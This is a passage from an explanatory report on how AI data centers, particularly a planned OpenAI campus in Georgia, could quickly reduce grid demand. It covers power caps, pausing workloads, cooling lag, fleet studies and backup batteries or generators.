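An operator can also keep a job running on fewer chips. This is simplest for interactive inference, in which a trained model answers users who are waiting. Many copies of the model usually run side by side, so the software can stop sending requests to some of them, let them finish the answers in progress, and leave their chips idle. Finishing may take a few seconds for a short chat reply and several minutes for a long piece of reasoning. Varun Sivaram, Emerald AI's chief executive, told Latitude Media, an energy news outlet, that some forms of this are called autoscaling. Data centers already use it to match the number of active chips to the number of requests.

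Shrinking a training run is harder, because each chip holds part of the model or works on part of the data. The job typically has to save a checkpoint, stop, divide the work among fewer chips and start again. On a large run this would probably take minutes.

Restarting a job on fewer chips also makes its power fall too far and then rise again. Suppose a training run's chips draw 100 MW, and the operator wants to continue on 60% of them. When the job stops, all the chips go idle and together draw about 20 MW. After the restart, the working chips draw 60 MW and the idle ones 8 MW, for a total of 68 MW. The site controller would have to cut another 48 MW elsewhere by the time the job restarted, or the campus's demand would rise back above its limit.

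The timings below for whole clusters are estimates, and the savings apply to the chips alone.

| Control | Time needed | Power saved per affected chip | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower power cap | About 0.1 seconds at the chip, a few seconds across a site | 17–25% with a modest slowdown, more with a larger one | One chip with a low cap slows the whole training run |
| Pause with progress left in memory | Seconds | About 80% | A breakdown loses work since the last checkpoint |
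| Pause after saving a checkpoint | Seconds to minutes | About 80% | Slow storage can miss the deadline |
| Fewer chips for user requests | Seconds to minutes | About 80% on the idle chips | Users may wait longer |
| Fewer chips for training | Usually minutes | About 80% on the idle chips | Power drops too far, then rebounds |

### The power that remains

Even if every job stopped, the campus would still draw a lot of electricity, known as its idle floor. An idle chip still needs power for its memory and network links, and some current leaks through its transistors even when they aren't switching. The rest of the server needs power too. *Quantifying and Attributing Power Flexibility from GPU-Heavy Data Centers* (Ji, Crozier and Liska, 2026) simulates a data center, assuming that a server with four GPUs draws 3,000 watts at full load and 900 watts when idle. The server's idle floor is therefore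 30% of its full-load power, compared with about 20% for the H100 chip alone.

Network switches and storage serve the whole cluster, so they mostly stay on when individual jobs stop. At Meta's site, the network that links the GPUs uses 8–9% of the power. Switching servers off would save more, but shutting them down and restarting them takes minutes and clears their memory.

GPUs account for more than 70% of the power in Meta's GPU racks but a smaller share of the site's total, because the site also supplies other racks, the network and cooling. Its roughly 83,000 GPUs would draw about 80 MW at the planned cap of 960 watts each, or 53% of the 150 MW total.

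If the Georgia campus had the same proportions, its GPUs would draw about 1,700 MW at full load. The other loads are assumed for illustration: 1,100 MW for processors, memory, storage and networks, and 400 MW for cooling and electrical losses. Computing equipment would then receive 87.5% of the power, within the 80–90% that Sivaram gives for newer AI data centers.

A cut of 1,000 MW would be 59% of the power the GPUs use. If only the GPUs drew less power, and the operator reduced their use only by pausing them, it would have to pause 74% of them. The real share could be lower because processors and fans also draw less in an idle server. If the servers used 79% of the site's power, as GPU racks do in Meta's plan, and still drew 30% of their running power when idle, as Ji and colleagues assume, the operator would have to pause 57% of them.

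### Cooling follows later

When the chips slow down, they produce less heat, and the cooling system eventually needs less power. The total reduction is therefore:

*Meter cut = chip cut + cooling cut that follows*

The second part arrives late because the cooling water, pipes and equipment are still warm. Pumps and fans also slow down gradually and have a minimum speed. In the model that Constantinescu and Atienza use, pump power can't fall below 20% of its full-load level, and fan power can't fall below 15%.

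Suppose the GPUs cut 900 MW and the cooling system eventually saves another 100 MW. The meter might show a cut of only 900 MW after one minute, and the full 1,000 MW perhaps a quarter of an hour later. For the campus to cut 1,000 MW within a minute, the GPUs would have to cut the full amount at first, unless batteries covered the other 100 MW. Once the cooling power had fallen, about 100 MW could go back to the GPUs.

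If a controller is programmed as though cooling power always falls in proportion to chip power, the campus will commit to a larger cut than it can deliver. By Constantinescu and Atienza's figures, the shortfall at the meter is 4 to 7 percentage points, or 40 to 70 MW on a 1,000 MW commitment. Those figures apply to water-cooled supercomputers in Europe. Georgia's hot summers would add a difficulty, because cooling demand could rise during the event as the afternoon got warmer. At Meta's site, cooling and other mechanical equipment sometimes briefly used more power than planned in summer.

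The cooling system can also help with the initial cut if it has a store of cold water. An operator could turn the cooling down first and let the water warm up within safe limits. In a simulation by Ji and colleagues, shifting cooling this way reliably reduced demand for short periods. But the system would have to remove the extra heat later, so it would use more power after the event.

### A sixty-second budget

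The schedule below illustrates how the Georgia campus could cut 1,000 MW with no advance notice. It uses the same assumed 1,700 MW of GPU power and excludes any savings from cooling. Every GPU first drops to 75% of its normal power, then about 62% of them pause and fall to 20% of normal.

| Time after the signal | What happens | Total cut at the meter by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 seconds | The message arrives, and the site controller checks it and reads the current load | 0 MW |
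| 2–5 seconds | The controller divides the cut, and the schedulers choose jobs and stop starting new ones | 0 MW |
| 5–20 seconds | Servers lower their power caps in steps while the chosen jobs start saving their progress | 425 MW |
| 20–50 seconds | Jobs pause in small groups as they finish saving | 1,000 MW |
| 50–60 seconds | The controller compares the meter with the target and adjusts the caps | 1,000 MW |

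Power falls by about 28 MW a second while the caps tighten, and by about 19 MW a second while the jobs pause. The first jobs to pause have 15 seconds to save their progress, and the last have 45. A run that needed 140 seconds to save could either keep running under its power cap, reducing power only by the amount the cap allows, or stop without saving its progress.

In this example, the caps alone would save 425 MW, leaving the campus 575 MW short. To get the whole 1,000 MW from caps, the operator would have to reduce every GPU to 41% of its normal power, which would greatly reduce performance. Caps can cut power fairly deeply when necessary. In a separate test in Virginia, Williams and colleagues limited H100 chips, which can draw up to 700 watts, to 375 watts. If the Georgia campus cut the power of every chip still running by 45%, it would have to pause about 40% of its GPUs instead of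 62%.

After the first few minutes, once cooling had made its share of the power cut, the operator could restart some of the paused jobs. If cooling saved 100 MW and the original 25% caps stayed in place, the share of paused GPUs could fall from about 62% to 51%.

In the last ten seconds, a controller that used a seven-second average, as Meta's does, would have time for perhaps one correction. The London trial had power readings from the chips every second, but the more complete rack readings came only every 20 seconds or every minute, so Emerald's software used a model to estimate the total in between. A campus making a one-minute cut would benefit from reading its main meter about every second.

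Power readings from inside the building can also be wrong. Meta found that the power supplies in its racks consistently reported more power than the racks were using. It corrected these readings with more accurate sensors on the panels that feed groups of racks. If the Georgia campus relied on uncorrected readings, it could overestimate how much it had cut its demand.

### What could delay or defeat the cut

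The signal to cut power might not arrive, because storms that strain the grid can also damage communication lines. The campus therefore needs a rule for what to do when it loses contact. If it kept running as normal, it could miss a real emergency. If it treated lost contact as an order to cut power, a broken network cable could needlessly remove 1,000 MW of demand from the grid. Two independent links would make either mistake less likely. The controller would also have to verify each message, because a forged one could trigger the same sudden loss of demand.

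A campus this large would probably have separate clusters for training, research and users' requests, and perhaps other companies as tenants, so several schedulers may have to act together. If ten clusters each had to cut 100 MW and one didn't respond, the other nine would each have to cut about 11 MW more, and the controller might not detect the problem until most of the minute had passed. An operator could keep extra jobs ready to pause in case this happens. Individual servers can cause smaller errors, for example if one restarts during the event and returns with its normal power cap instead of the reduced one.

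Smoothing hardware could also use up much of the minute. *EasyRider*'s prototype protects the grid by spreading sudden changes in a rack's power over 30 seconds or more. With such equipment, if jobs paused 50 seconds after the signal, the campus's demand on the grid might not finish falling until 80 seconds or more after the signal. Jobs would have to pause sooner, which would leave less time to save checkpoints.

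New jobs can cancel the power savings from freeing chips. In London, the scheduler started another job whenever chips became available, as a scheduler normally should. During a cut, however, it could fill the chips that the controller had just freed, so the controller would have to hold the queue or keep a cap on those chips.

User requests can move in a similar way. When Williams and colleagues reduced power at a cluster in Virginia, software sent some of its traffic to a cluster in Chicago, where an autoscaler put more chips into use. This helped the Virginia grid because the Chicago cluster was hundreds of miles away. If both clusters had been on the same campus, the second would have used part of the power saved at the first. The Georgia campus would therefore need a limit on its total power that applied to every scheduler and autoscaler.

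## Which AI workloads can be slowed, paused or moved?

Operators can slow almost any AI job a little. They can also pause work that nobody is waiting for, such as training runs, experiments and overnight document processing. Pausing a service that answers users would cause an outage, but operators can send its requests to another site that already has the model loaded and has spare chips.

The size of the cut depends on what the campus is running when the utility asks for it. In a fleet of about 155,000 AI chips at Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, stopping every interruptible job at once would have cut the data centers' power by about 6%. OpenAI has offered cuts of up to 31% in Georgia.

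### Why a large training run moves as one

The chips in a large training run work in step because they are all training the same model. Each chip processes its share of the data and calculates how the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) should change. The chips then combine their results so they all begin the next step with the same version of the model. Most software for this exchange makes every GPU wait until the last one is ready, according to *Efficient AllReduce with Stragglers* (2025).

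The run is therefore only as fast as its slowest chip. If a step normally takes 10 seconds and a power cap slows 1% of the chips by a fifth, those chips need 12.5 seconds. The other 99% finish on time and wait, so the whole run slows by a fifth.

Faulty machines cause the same kind of delay without a power cap. One GPU running below its normal clock speed can hold back all the others, according to *Guard* (2026), which describes a system for finding slow machines in training clusters. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) estimated from job records that slow workers wasted 10.4% of GPU-hours. In jobs that took more than three times as long as they should have, fewer than 3% of the workers caused the delay.

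An operator can save some power by capping only the faster chips. *Lit Silicon* (2025) points out that these chips use extra power to finish early and then wait, so a carefully chosen cap on them needn't slow the job. But an operator could keep that cap on all year, and it would then provide no extra saving in an emergency.

A training run can pause for hours without harming the model. But the chips hold matching pieces of its state, so if even some of them lose the data in their memory, the whole run has to return to its last checkpoint. With a checkpoint every half hour, a run that stops without saving loses an average of 15 minutes of work on every chip.

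Moving a large run is rarely practical. A 14-terabyte checkpoint, the size assumed earlier for a trillion-parameter model, would take nearly five minutes to cross a link carrying 400 gigabits a second. The bigger problem is that a run using 500 MW would need a similar block of idle chips at another site, and few companies would buy that many chips and leave them unused.

Researchers disagree about how flexible training is, partly because they mean different kinds of flexibility. *Nuclear fusion for AI* (2026), which argues for powering data centers with fusion, describes training centers as much less flexible than conventional cloud data centers and says their work is hard to move between sites. *Flexible Training Workloads in Large-Scale AI Data Centers for Transient-Stability Support* (2026) describes training as more flexible than inference because the jobs are long and easier to reschedule.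 Georgia Power needs one site to use less power for a limited time, so how easily a job can be delayed matters more there than how hard it is to move.

### Reinforcement learning, experiments and batch work

After the main training run, developers train the model further to follow instructions, use tools and solve problems. Much of this post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, software scores them, and the training program adjusts the model toward the higher-scoring ones. Some chips generate the attempts and others update the model.

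The generating chips don't have to work in step, so an operator can slow or idle some of them and the run continues with fewer attempts per hour. The updating chips behave like those in an ordinary training run, and they have to wait if attempts arrive too slowly. A pause can also force attempts that are using live tools to start again, because a website or test program may time out before the model resumes.

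Generation could move to another site if that site regularly received the updated model. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model is 2 terabytes and would take about 40 seconds to send over the same link. This might work for a run already spread over several sites, but an operator couldn't set it up after the utility had called for a power cut-back.

Researchers also run many smaller experiments, and evaluations that measure what a model can do. Each job uses relatively few chips, so the scheduler can pause as many jobs as it needs to match the size of the cut, though researchers then wait longer for their results. Slowing some of these jobs is worse than pausing them, because an experiment that measures speed or an evaluation with a time limit could give a wrong result under a power cap.

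Batch work is the easiest to interrupt. An operator with ten million documents to process by morning can stop after the current ones and lose almost nothing. Another site can take over the rest if it has the model and the documents. But this flexibility shrinks as the deadline approaches. A job that needs six more hours and is due in eight can pause for two hours, but not for four.

### Work for users who are waiting

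An operator can slow interactive inference with a power cap, which makes each answer take somewhat longer. The possible reduction in power is usually smaller than with training. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers* (2026) modeled data centers that reduced their load to help a grid, and found that a training center supplied 84.1% of the total reduction in energy use. The training center's largest cut was 65 MW, compared with less than 6 MW for two inference centers combined.

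Much of that difference comes from the model's assumptions. Its inference centers were smaller and had to serve urgent requests without loss of quality. Slowing the less urgent requests could reduce the power they used by only about 22%.

Sending requests elsewhere can cut a site's power demand more. A typical question is a few kilobytes of text and can cross the country in a fraction of a second. The model is hundreds of millions of times larger, and loading it onto new chips can take minutes. So a request can move within seconds only if the receiving site has already loaded the model. That site also needs free chips, or the request will wait in a queue.

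Luo and Yang (2026), in *AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand*, express the time limit as a sum:

*Total delay = user to service + (m × service to chips) + queue + computing*

Here *m* is the number of exchanges between the service that receives the request and the chips that run the model. If moving the work adds 40 milliseconds to each exchange, a reply that needs only one exchange arrives 40 milliseconds later, which no user would notice. A reply that needs 50, perhaps because the model searches several databases, arrives two seconds later.

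Long conversations are also harder to move because of the cache, the intermediate results that chips keep for text they have already processed. A new site without that cache has to process the whole conversation again, which takes extra time and power. Luo and Yang also include legal limits, since some data may have to stay in a particular place.

In the test that moved requests from Virginia to Chicago, Williams and colleagues ran the same model on 80 H100 GPUs at each site, and a router chose between the sites based on how quickly they replied. When they capped the chips in Virginia, about 10% of the traffic moved. Chicago's power rose by 3.1 kilowatts, about 5% of that cluster's 60 kilowatts. Users in Virginia would have waited about 30 milliseconds longer for the start of an answer, while the wait in Chicago rose only briefly.

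A benchmark program generated the traffic rather than real users. The researchers also reduced the power over 15 minutes, which gave the router far more time than a one-minute cut would. Chicago also had spare chips. To move 300 MW of inference away from Georgia, OpenAI would need roughly that much unused capacity elsewhere, possibly on a weekday afternoon when many Americans were using its services. The other sites would also have to be outside the heat wave.

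Google already moves computing between sites. E&E News' *How Google turned its climate program into an AI booster* describes a platform that Google created in 2020 to run energy-intensive tasks where renewable power was plentiful, and now also uses to reduce demand at grid peaks. In March 2026, Google's head of advanced energy reported that the company had contracts with several US utilities for 1,000 MW of demand response (Terrell 2026, *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth*). OpenAI has promised the same amount at a single campus. Under its contracts, Google can limit or shift some of its machine-learning work, but Terrell acknowledges that this will be possible only at certain locations.

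### Agents that work for hours

A long-running agent is an AI system that works on a task for minutes or hours, alternating between reasoning and using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Slowing it is often harmless because the user is usually doing something else. The software running the agent can also pause it between steps by saving its conversation and files.

While an AI agent is paused, its login to an outside system may expire, or a website may cancel its half-finished booking. Moving an agent to another site requires either moving its files and running programs too or reaching them over the network. The extra network delay hardly matters in an hour-long task, but the new site may have to reprocess a very long record of the agent's work.

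The timings in this table are engineering estimates.

| Work | Slow it? | Pause it? | Move it? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large training run | Yes, within seconds, if all its chips slow together | Yes, in seconds to minutes | Rarely | Every chip loses unsaved work |
| Reinforcement learning and other post-training | Yes, within seconds | Yes, in seconds to minutes | Sometimes, for generating attempts | Attempts that use live tools time out |
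| Experiments and evaluations | Usually, within seconds | Yes, in seconds to minutes | Often, in minutes | Researchers wait, and timed tests give wrong results |
| Batch work | Yes, within seconds | Yes, usually in seconds | Often, if the data and model are there | Results miss their deadline |
| Interactive inference | A little, within seconds | No | Within seconds, if the model and spare chips are there | Users wait longer or get errors |
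| Long-running agents | Usually, within seconds | Between steps | With difficulty | Logins and tool sessions expire |

### How much of a real fleet could stop

AI companies rarely publish how much of their computing goes to each kind of work. In 2026, Alibaba released unusually detailed records covering 155,410 GPUs in 17 clusters over 185 days. The records list each job's type, its priority and how heavily it used its chips. Li (2026) used them in *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* to estimate how much power the operator could have cut in each hour.

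The records contain no power readings, so Li estimated power draw from the type of chip and how busy it was, then repeated the calculation 300 times with different assumptions. The fleet drew an estimated 55.8 MW on average, including cooling.

Li counted only low-priority jobs as immediately eligible for a cut, because Alibaba's scheduler already had a procedure for stopping them at short notice. These jobs used 5.99 MW. If they stopped, their GPUs would still draw 2.44 MW while idle, so the cut would average 3.55 MW.

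That is 12.1% of workload power, which in Li's study means the 29.4 MW used by GPUs assigned to jobs, but only 6.35% of the whole facility's power. The facility's non-workload power goes to ordinary processors, unassigned GPUs, cooling and electrical losses, and Li assumed that none of this would fall when the jobs stopped. If cooling and losses fell in proportion, the cut would be 4.26 MW, or 7.6% of the facility's power.

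A utility's meter measures the whole site, so 6.35% is the right figure to compare with the 31% in Georgia. Applied to 3,200 MW, 6.35% would be about 200 MW, a fifth of what OpenAI has offered.

Alibaba could probably have cut more power by also pausing high-priority training and offline inference (a form of batch work), which used another 33% of workload power. Li left these jobs out of the immediate cut because they might need to save their work, move or restart. If pausing them all had saved the same proportion of their power as pausing the low-priority jobs, the total cut would have reached about 9.3 MW, or 17% of the facility's power. Most of the remaining workload, such as online inference, had to keep running.

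### Why one percentage is not enough

An average is a poor guide to whether the cut will be available when the utility needs it, because the amount of low-priority work varies and may be unusually low on the day of a heat wave. Li therefore calculated how much eligible power would have lasted through an entire event in 95% of the possible starting hours. It was 2.51 MW for a one-hour event, 2.32 MW for four hours and 1.95 MW for 24 hours.

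A planner who multiplied the fleet's workload power by the average share of 12.1% would have overestimated these amounts by 17% for one hour, 25% for four hours and 47% for 24 hours. A lower percentage that matched the four-hour amount would have made the one-hour estimate 6% too low and the 24-hour estimate 17% too high. Some planning models assume that operators can interrupt 20% of a data center's total load. For a four-hour event, that assumption would have produced an estimate 3.8 times the amount Li found.

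Combining clusters made the cut more dependable. For a four-hour event, a single cluster could reliably cut its demand by 38% of its average eligible power, while 13 clusters together could reliably cut theirs by 66%. The gain would have been larger if the clusters' loads had not tended to rise and fall together. A campus with several clusters might benefit similarly, though a single training run spread across all of them would reduce the benefit.

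Li concludes that contracts should specify how long the cut lasts, how reliable it must be, and how much of the eligible power the operator can actually remove. *A Critical Review of Grid Integration Challenges and Flexibility Opportunities* (2026) also argues that kinds of flexibility should be treated separately, because postponing computing by a day is a different service from changing power use quickly.

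Even Li's dependable figures are upper limits, because nobody tested the estimates by stopping jobs. If the controls achieved only half of the estimated cut, the four-hour figure would fall to 1.16 MW. The records also come from only one company, Alibaba, and because they are hourly, they can't show whether it could have made the cut within a minute.

### Postponing jobs before they start

With enough warning, an operator can delay jobs that haven't started instead of interrupting running ones. *Grid Demand Flexibility Assessment of AI Data Centers* (Su, Du and Wang, 2026) tested this in a simulation based on one day of older Alibaba records, with 7,828 jobs. The software could change when batch jobs started but couldn't interrupt them afterward.

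The simulated servers drew about 540 kilowatts. Using only the delays already in the job records, the software could cut demand by 10.8 kilowatts, or 2%, for 25 minutes in the afternoon. When it could also delay each job by up to its own running time, the reduction rose to 32.5 kilowatts, or 6% (the paper rounds it to 7%). This required delaying 78 jobs by an average of almost two and a half hours.

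The servers could sustain smaller power cuts for longer. At one intermediate setting for the allowed delay, they could cut demand by 10 kilowatts for 340 minutes, but by 20 kilowatts for only 120 minutes.

Li found even less room for delay in the newer records. New high-priority jobs that had waited at least an hour amounted to only 0.008 MW on average. Other jobs may also have been able to wait, since the records show how long Alibaba delayed each job, not how long a delay its users would have accepted.

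Ji and colleagues simulated a busier site, with 400 GPUs and a queue of large jobs such as AI training. When the price of electricity tripled for an hour, the site used 5% less power that hour under their scheduler than under an ordinary first-come, first-served one. Larger cuts required much higher prices because they meant giving up revenue from jobs.

When the scheduler had data on upcoming jobs, it could cut power by 19.6% with 100 jobs over the simulated period but by only 4.9% with 200, because a full site has few gaps into which it can move work. The scheduler could also cut more power when the jobs differed in how hard they used their GPUs, because it could run the lighter ones during the expensive hour. The cut was 23.8% with varied jobs and 18.3% when all the jobs were alike.

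### What mix of work would reach 31%

These studies suggest that ordinary scheduling would fall far short of the Georgia figure. But Li stopped only low-priority jobs and didn't slow the others, and the two scheduling studies didn't test pausing jobs that were already running. OpenAI could pause even its most important training run and cap the power of the chips that kept working.

If the GPUs draw 1,700 MW, as assumed earlier, and two-thirds of that power goes to work that can be paused, the campus could cut just over 1,000 MW. This assumes that pausing saves 80% of a chip's power and that a moderate power cap saves 17% on the chips still serving users. The pausable work could be any mix of training, reinforcement learning, experiments and batch jobs, as long as the large runs could save their progress in time. A smaller pausable share would be enough if the processors and cooling also used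 less power.

If only half of the GPU power went to pausable work, the same measures would cut demand by about 825 MW, or 26% of the campus's full load. If pausable work used 30% of the GPU power, they would cut about 610 MW. To reach 1,000 MW in that case, OpenAI would have to send roughly half of its user requests to other sites or slow them much more.

The chips also have to be drawing a lot of power before the cut for it to save much. Li estimates that Alibaba's low-priority jobs ran their GPUs at about half of their rated power, so stopping them saved only 59% of the power the GPUs were using. Chips in a large training run usually draw more, so pausing them can save more.

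The mix of workloads could change over a 25-year contract. A campus built mainly for training might later serve far more users, which would shrink the share of its demand that can be cut, even if its total demand stayed the same. To keep the full 1,000 MW reduction available, OpenAI might have to reserve enough pausable work for the campus and put new user services elsewhere.

### One company or many customers

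A cloud provider rents its chips to customers and may not know what they are running or whether they have saved their work. It has usually promised them a level of service, so it can't simply pause their jobs. It could sell cheaper contracts that allow interruptions, but the share of its power demand that it could cut would then depend on how many customers accepted them.

OpenAI can decide for itself which of its training runs should wait. It can also require all its teams to save checkpoints often and to label each job by how much delay it can tolerate. Companies often mark their own research "high priority" because of an internal deadline, which their managers can change.

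Fewer users also make the work easier to predict. In Ji and colleagues' simulation, a scheduler with information only about jobs already in the queue reduced energy use in the expensive hour by 12.1 kilowatt-hours per 100 servers. The reduction rose to 26.2 kilowatt-hours when a day's jobs were known in advance, and to 71.3, roughly a third of what the servers would otherwise have used, when all five days' jobs were known. No company can predict its jobs perfectly, but the researchers expect in-house training centers to come closer than commercial ones with many customers.

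OpenAI would lose some of that advantage if it kept the campus completely full or ran only a few enormous jobs. Pausing a training run whose GPUs use 600 MW cuts demand by about 480 MW at once, which is too much if the utility needs only 300 MW. The operator could cap the run's power instead, or pause several smaller jobs if the campus had enough of them. OpenAI also has service agreements with customers who buy access to its models, so the part of the campus serving them would face much the same limits as a commercial cloud.

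## Could batteries or generators make the cut instead?

Batteries or generators could make the whole cut without slowing any chips. Georgia Power measures the campus's demand at the meter, so 1,000 MW supplied by equipment on the campus would lower the reading by 1,000 MW. Batteries can do that within seconds. But sustaining the cut through a four-hour peak takes 48 times as much storage as sustaining it for five minutes while an operator pauses jobs in order. The most practical design probably starts the cut with batteries and continues it by reducing computing.

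The public can't tell whether the Georgia contract allows the cut to come from batteries or generators. A county official said OpenAI plans to install batteries there instead of diesel generators, but was talking about backup power.

### Why the source of the cut may matter

The meter reading depends on three quantities:

*Power from the grid = power the site uses − battery output − generator output*

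Writing for CSIS, Arushi Sharma Frank argues that the grid operator can be "agnostic" about whether software, batteries or generators make the cut, as long as telemetry (continuous power readings from the site) can verify the cut. Sharma Frank also advises Emerald AI and developers working on battery storage. DCFlex, a research project on flexible data centers, also counts backup generators and batteries as sources of flexibility, according to Canary Media.

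Georgia Power might still care which method a campus uses. If a battery runs out or a generator trips, the demand returns to the grid immediately, possibly when the grid is least able to meet it, whereas paused jobs stay paused until somebody restarts them.

### What is planned in Effingham County

Georgia Power's July announcement is too loosely worded to settle whether batteries would count. In it, OpenAI agrees to "reduce its power use," which, taken literally, rules out batteries because the site would keep using as much power as before. But the utility also has the right to reduce the energy it delivers, and batteries would make that reduction possible.

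The contract presumably settles whether batteries or generators could make the cut, but its redacted terms are trade secrets. Landers (2026) reports in *PSC deadline arrives for Georgia Power's 3.2 gigawatt OpenAI data center contract* that Peter Hubbard, a Georgia utility commissioner, said the terms would stay secret even after the parties signed.

OpenAI has been open to on-site power in general. In its 2025 filing to FERC, it argued that data centers could support the grid in extreme heat or cold when paired with generation, flexible load and demand response. In its July post about Effingham County, OpenAI doesn't mention batteries or generators, and it lists design among the matters that still need significant work.

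County manager Tim Callanan said at an information session in August that OpenAI planned a battery backup system rather than diesel generators on site, according to Effingham Herald's *AI Data Centers*. Georgia Tech researchers at the same event said they didn't know what type of backup the campus would have, or how much. One of them, Akanksha Menon, cautioned that batteries suit short-term use and may not be practical as the only backup for a site needing hundreds of megawatts.

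Residents evidently expect a large battery installation. In the Effingham Herald's *Effingham Residents Press Commissioners Over OpenAI Data Center*, local attorney Kenny Lak objects to putting large-scale battery storage over permeable soil that feeds an aquifer. Callanan told the same meeting that OpenAI had discussed equipment and training for emergency crews, because battery fires need different techniques.

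Another resident said that hurricanes already leave rural customers without power for 8 to 14 days. Running the full campus for one day would take 76,800 MWh, far more than any battery plant can hold. So if OpenAI goes without generators, its backup batteries would mainly carry the campus through short faults and give it time to shut down properly. Batteries of that size would also suit the first few minutes of a demand response event.

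### Four ways to replace grid power

The times below are typical engineering values, and none is a specification for the Georgia campus.

| Source | Time to full output | How long it lasts | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup batteries in the building | Milliseconds | About 5–15 minutes | The site also needs them for real outages |
| Grid-scale batteries | About a second | Usually 2–4 hours | They have to recharge |
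| Diesel generators | 10 seconds to a minute | A day or more with full tanks | Air rules restrict their hours |
| Gas engines and small turbines | About 2–10 minutes from a standstill | As long as gas arrives | Too slow for a one-minute cut without help |

Data centers keep batteries in several places, and an operator can't necessarily use all of them for demand response. Slides by Gerber (2026), published by Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, distinguish outdoor units that interact with the grid from indoor rooms of uninterruptible power supplies (UPS) and from small units in or beside the racks, which serve only as backup.

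A conventional UPS also supplies only the machines connected to it. If a third of the units carried their full load for five minutes, they could be drained while the others stayed full. The operator would want to choose units whose servers were about to pause anyway. It would also have to switch them to battery in groups, since thousands of units leaving the grid together would repeat what happened in Virginia.

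Newer equipment combines the UPS and the grid-scale battery. Construction Dive describes one such system from FlexGen and Rosendin, which can also smooth out voltage swings. In Utility Dive, NVIDIA argues that site batteries should keep GPUs running through grid disturbances instead of letting the whole facility disconnect. NVIDIA wants data centers connected so that it can sell them chips, but its engineering point is sound. The same equipment that makes the planned cut would also address the Virginia problem.

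**Diesel generators** are the usual backup at data centers. Virginia alone has permitted more than 9,000 of them, according to *Frequently Asked Air Questions (FAAQs)*, a guide from the law firm Williams Mullen. They are cheap to buy but expensive to run, as the textbook chapter *Diesel Generators* explains, so they would suit a job that needs them for fifty hours a year. Replacing 1,000 MW would take about 400 generators of 2.5 MW each.

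Air pollution rules are the obstacle to using generators. According to the Compute Law Blog, new engines used only for emergencies face fairly modest federal emission limits. In return, federal rules restrict when they can run. An owner can run them without limit when the site loses power, but has traditionally had only 100 hours a year for testing and maintenance. Up to 50 of those hours can go to non-emergency use, though generally not to reducing peak demand or earning money from a utility. A narrow exception applies when a local grid operator is trying to prevent an overload or voltage collapse.

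Routine peak relief under a contract like Georgia's would probably fall outside that exception. Even if regulators allowed it, 50 hours would cover only twelve four-hour events. An operator who wanted to run generators beyond these limits would need a non-emergency permit, which usually requires cleaner engines or exhaust treatment. States can also set tighter limits.

The rules exist because these engines pollute heavily. South Coast AQMD's *Emergency Generators*, a fact sheet from the air regulator for much of greater Los Angeles, says that diesel emergency engines emit 200 to 600 times as much nitrogen oxide per unit of electricity as new or well-controlled gas power stations. Nitrogen oxides help form smog, which is worst on the hot, sunny days when a southern utility would call for the cut. One 4,000 MWh event could release about 26 metric tons of nitrogen oxides and unburned hydrocarbons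 if the engines ran at the federal limit for large emergency engines, 6.4 grams per kilowatt-hour for the two combined.

Almost 550 people spoke or wrote to Wisconsin regulators about generators at an AI campus in Port Washington, and nearly all wanted a more thorough review, according to The Daily Reporter (2026). The regulators had already made a preliminary finding that emissions would stay within state and federal standards.

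Gas engines and turbines can run for days, and OpenAI's partners have bought many of them. At Abilene, the developer Crusoe got a permit for a 360 MW plant in six days and has ordered 29 turbines adapted from jet engines, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Construction Owners' *Oracle and OpenAI to Power New Texas Data Center Off the Grid* reports that another Texas site, in Shackelford County, is to have 197 gas engines for its main supply and 13 for backup.

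Those projects don't show that gas would work for demand response. A site that runs entirely off the grid has no grid demand to cut, and engines already at full output can't supply any more. The Georgia campus would need 1,000 MW of generators standing idle for most of the year. That is more than the capacity of the 800 MW turbine Georgia Power is adding at Plant McIntosh in the same county. The generators would do the same job as the power stations the utility hopes to avoid building. OpenAI would pay for them, which might please other customers, but the fuel and emissions would be much the same. Gas can also run short in a severe freeze, when homes need it for heating and wells may ice up.

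### Five minutes or four hours

The battery a campus needs depends on power multiplied by time. Covering 1,000 MW for five minutes takes:

*1,000 MW × 5/60 hours ≈ 83 MWh*

Covering it for four hours takes:

*1,000 MW × 4 hours = 4,000 MWh*

Complete grid-scale battery systems have recently cost roughly $100 to $250 per kilowatt-hour, with US projects usually toward the upper end. At $200, the four-hour battery would cost $800 million. The 83 MWh needed for the five-minute battery would cost only $17 million, but an ordinary grid battery releases its energy over two hours or more, so one that size would deliver only about 42 MW. Getting 1,000 MW from two-hour batteries would take 2,000 MWh and cost $400 million.

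UPS batteries can discharge fully in minutes. They cost more per kilowatt-hour, but the campus will need something like them anyway. If it installed enough to supply all 3,200 MW for five minutes, they would hold about 267 MWh, and the cut would use 31% of that. The other 183 MWh could supply the remaining 2,200 MW for another five minutes if the buildings could share it.

The four-hour Georgia battery would be among the largest at any data center, though another planned project may be of similar size. Pacifico Energy plans 1,800 MW of batteries beside 7,650 MW of gas generation at GW Ranch, an off-grid site in West Texas, according to Fortune (2026). Assuming those batteries last two hours, they would hold 3,600 MWh. Fortune also cites a BloombergNEF projection of 9,800 MWh of storage paired with gas at data centers through 2030; the Georgia battery would equal about 40% of that. In April,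 xAI was installing rows of Tesla batteries beside the turbines for its Colossus data center. The batteries at both sites help gas generators follow sudden changes in computing load, so neither project shows that a battery can relieve a public grid for four hours.

OpenAI does plan to use batteries elsewhere. New solar generation and battery storage are to power its 1,200 MW site in Milam County, Texas, according to pv magazine USA's *SB Energy secures $1 billion from OpenAI and SoftBank* (2026).

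A battery can also sit on the utility's side of the campus's meter. The utility DTE will add storage for a campus that Related Digital is building for Oracle in Michigan, and the project will pay for it, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Is AI’s power problem becoming the US energy storage market’s golden opportunity?*. The utility can use such a battery to help the grid whenever it chooses, without any promise from the data center. But the battery wouldn't count as a cut in the campus's demand, and it couldn't keep the servers running if the campus lost its grid connection.

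### Batteries first, computing after

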